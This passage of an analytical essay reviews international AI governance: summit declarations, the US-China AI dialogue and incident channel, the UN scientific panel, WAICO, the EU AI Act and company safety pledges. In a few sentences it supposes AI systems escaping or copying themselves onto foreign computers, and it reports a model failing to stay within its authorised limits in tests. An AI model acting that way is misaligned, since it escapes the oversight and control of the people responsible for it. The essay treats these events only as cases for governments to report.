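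## What governments and developers have agreed on AI so far

Governments have issued declarations, started talks and founded international bodies, but they have signed nothing as ambitious as these charters. Some companies have promised to let outsiders examine their work. These arrangements differ mainly in how much control a participant gives up, so it helps to rank them by that.

| Step | What A and B would do | Closest examples |
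|---|---|---|
| Common wording | Sign a text that each can interpret for itself | Summit declarations |
| Exchange of information | Tell each other about tests and accidents | The US-China dialogue and incident channel |
| Joint assessment of facts | Let the same people examine both systems | Joint tests by allied governments, a UN scientific panel |
| Collective decision | Follow a rule that one of them may have voted against | EU law |
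| Binding settlement of disputes | Do what a third party rules | EU courts, for EU members |

### Declarations that bind nobody

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but left each country to make its own policy. Getting the two main rivals to acknowledge a shared danger was an achievement, although the declaration didn't require either to change anything it was doing.

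At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it, which makes the promise less strict than it looks. Governments said they would work on common limits in time for the following summit.

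That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its statement contained no such limits. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

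All three countries signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His statement didn't contradict the declaration, which imposed no rules on those who signed it.

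The declarations therefore haven't become steadily more ambitious. New Delhi's had many more signatories than Bletchley's, but they committed to less, and Bletchley's warning was more specific. Downs and his colleagues made the same point about treaties, arguing that states most easily keep those that require little.

### What the United States and China tell each other

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would try again. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) attributes this partly to a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse AI. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford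 University's DigiChina, were unsure what the new channels would achieve.

The new talks between China and the US began in September as part of trade negotiations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry calls the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the two delegations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report.

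Negotiating AI and trade together could help rivals who need to compensate each other, because a side that gives way on one subject can ask for something on the other. However, a quarrel over trade could interrupt the talks on AI. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of what the two leaders had agreed on. The White House published the American list in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

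| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the new channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry says only that China respects the American choice. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term, though NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that China hasn't confirmed this.

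The two names probably make little practical difference, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The accounts differ more over Iran. In the American account, the leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while in the Chinese one they agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. Governments can cooperate for a long time under two slightly different texts, but a tribunal would have to decide which one counted. If A reported an accident with an ordinary chatbot and B replied that the channel was only for superintelligence, they would need someone to decide which text applied.

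The incident channel also needs much more detail. The White House gave no date for opening it and didn't define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. The channel will work only if both sides answer it, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

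Even with a working line of communication, each side would have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. If A admits that one of its systems has escaped, B can protect itself, but B also learns about a weakness and has a new grievance against A. Both sides may therefore report only what the other would notice anyway. They could encourage honesty by agreeing not to use promptly made reports as grounds for sanctions.

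### The November meetings

Bessent gave a speech in New York on 10 November about the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes his plan as combining shared testing methods, direct alerts and continued competition. He warned that the two countries' interests wouldn't always coincide and that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

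Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The talks on AI continued anyway, which is modest evidence that the two governments can keep talks about a shared danger separate from a conflict of interests.

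Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement, The Straits Times reported. That would go further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which was about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

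Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to add any, and he had often dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Now he said superintelligence "may be too super". But he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

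A day before this announcement, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed worldwide rules. The two positions are compatible if he will accept limits that he negotiates with one equally powerful country, but not limits set by a body in which smaller countries vote. Each side would then have a veto, as in the MIRI draft.

The Korea Times interpreted the exchange promised for November as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is correct, the exchange took place, because the leaders discussed AI there. UDN reports that the governments scheduled the next formal round of talks between their negotiating teams for 27 November.

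### Who examines the facts

In the exchange Bessent described, each country would still test its own models and tell the other how it had done so. Joint testing requires more trust, and so far it has been easier among allies. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and several others founded a network of government AI safety institutes that did not include China. The institutes tested the same models and found that small differences in method could change the results. A and B would therefore have to agree on the details of a test before running it, or each could blame the method for a result it disliked.

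In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel, which has both American and Chinese members, is supposed to summarise the evidence about AI without recommending policies, and it may not deal with military uses. The Assembly also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject and the two chairs summarise the discussion.

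The Trump administration opposed even this panel, calling it an overreach of the UN's powers. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Losing the vote had almost no effect on the United States because the panel can't tell any country what to do.

The American government is willing to compare testing methods with its main rival, but objects even to a panel that can only write reports. Its objection seems to be about who chooses the experts and whom they answer to. A and B might find it easier to appoint a small team together than to accept one chosen by the rest of the world, but countries without an AI project would then have no say in what the team examined.

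### WAICO and the treaties that already exist

In July 2026 China and its partners founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a permanent body for AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its headquarters will be in Shanghai and that the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

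*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's aims include wider cooperation, better access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). An organisation could pursue these aims by holding conferences or by making rules that bind its members. Where WAICO falls between the two depends on whether a majority can bind the minority, who settles disputes about the agreement and how easily a member can leave.

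Even strong rules wouldn't give WAICO much power over the leading projects unless more of their governments joined. Of the members named here, only China has companies close to the frontier. A would see that WAICO is based in B's country and includes most of the countries friendly to B, and would expect to lose disputes there. The members might still gain a good deal, because countries without advanced AI can use WAICO to ask China for access to technology, and China can use it to win support for its views on AI governance.

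The Council of Europe's convention on AI places binding duties on governments but lets either side in a dispute keep it out of court. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though they may exempt their national security activities. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method that both choose. A party can leave about three months after giving notice.

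The EU goes furthest in binding its members to a shared procedure. Most of its laws, including the AI Act, need only a qualified majority of the member governments, and the EU's court can rule against a government that disobeys them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. France, which wanted to protect its leading AI company, Mistral, held out longest. It dropped its objections after Germany backed a compromise, and all 27 governments approved the law in February 2024.

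This is a small example of a government with a domestic AI company accepting rules it had opposed. But France had first won some concessions, and it would not have left the EU over a single defeat. It had accepted the authority of the EU's court and its predecessor for about 70 years, and it depends on its neighbours for trade. A and B would have to create the procedure and the reasons to stay in it at the same time.

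### Who can overrule a company

Companies make most of the day-to-day decisions about advanced AI, so their promises matter as much as those of governments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

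An evaluator who works inside a company can see failed tests and unreleased models that an outsider would never hear about. This would help A and B, since each would otherwise have to rely on what the other chose to publish. But access alone would not let the evaluator stop a danger. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s, and they matter partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. It closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. An evaluator at an AI company would have comparable influence only if the company had agreed beforehand to obey, or if a government backed the evaluator.

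Later that month Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

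Under the accord, nobody can overrule a company that has signed. The auditor can criticise the company and the board committee can restrain its managers, but the committee is part of the company. The accord could still have some legal effect, because American regulators sometimes treat breaking a public promise as deceiving consumers. The accord covers only American companies, so it does nothing to reassure B.

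Companies have made costly decisions for the sake of safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This suggests that a developer will sometimes act on bad news about its own system. But because OpenAI made the decision itself, it is not evidence that a developer would do the same if a rival or a foreign panel gave the order.

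Clearer cases of developers obeying an outsider involve regulators with legal powers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made some changes and restored the service about four weeks later. The loss was temporary and limited to one country, and OpenAI could see what it had to do to end it. A company would find it much harder to accept a ruling that required it to give up its most powerful model permanently.

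A recent dispute resembled A and B's. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The two sides had no procedure of their own, but unlike A and B, they could take part of the dispute to a court that both already had to obey.

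The case also suggests that the example of A and B is too simple, because an American company argued for something like option X while the American government argued for something closer to Y. A government may want other countries' systems to refuse certain orders but its own system to obey them. If so, A's negotiators might find that part of their own side agrees with B.

### Shared dangers and shared values

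Most of these agreements aim to prevent outcomes that neither side wants, such as terrorists getting powerful AI or a machine starting a war by mistake. Governments don't need common values to do this. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding. Officers from the two navies met regularly to go through complaints, though their governments disagreed about much else.

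The Shenzhen statements therefore don't show that American and Chinese values are moving closer together. Both leaders can say that AI should remain under human control because they haven't said which humans should control it. B could even cite this principle in favour of option Y, arguing that a system that refuses a government's order is no longer under human control. A would answer that humans do control it, because they decided in advance what it should refuse.

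The word "incident" has the same difficulty. A and B would both report a system that copied itself onto foreign computers. But if a model helped citizens get around their government's censorship, B might call that a serious incident and expect A to fix it, while A might think the model was working as it should. The channel is likely to work best if the two sides limit it to a short list of events that both consider accidents.

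Still, agreement on dangers could make a later agreement on values easier. Officials who have dealt honestly with a few accidents would know whom to call and how far to trust what they are told. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen makes a similar argument for starting with farm trade, where results are easier to get than on AI or chips and can build trust.

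Talks have also turned into binding settlement before, in the trade system that began in 1948. In its early years, members dealt with complaints mainly through diplomacy. They gradually developed panels that used legal reasoning, and in 1995 they gave up the loser's power to block a ruling. By then, the same countries had brought hundreds of complaints against each other, so they knew roughly what they might win and lose.

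But this took 47 years, and AI companies may build systems that nobody can overrule much sooner than that. Trade disputes are also small enough that each side can lose some and win others. A and B could exchange information about accidents for years without practising what they would find hardest, which is carrying out a decision they believe is wrong.

The US-China talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but he has about two years left in office. In the models of repeated disputes, a party complies because it expects more rounds, and a change of president could end those rounds. Rules and staff that outlast both leaders would help more than another friendly meeting.

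The talks could do some harm if they made the race between A and B look safer than it was. But that is a weak reason to stop them, because without them A and B would still be racing, with less warning of accidents.

The incident channel could give both governments low-stakes practice at settling disputes. They could ask a small panel with a neutral chair to decide whether a particular event was one they had promised to report. Over a few years each side would probably lose several times, and the rest of the world could see whether the loser handed over the information.
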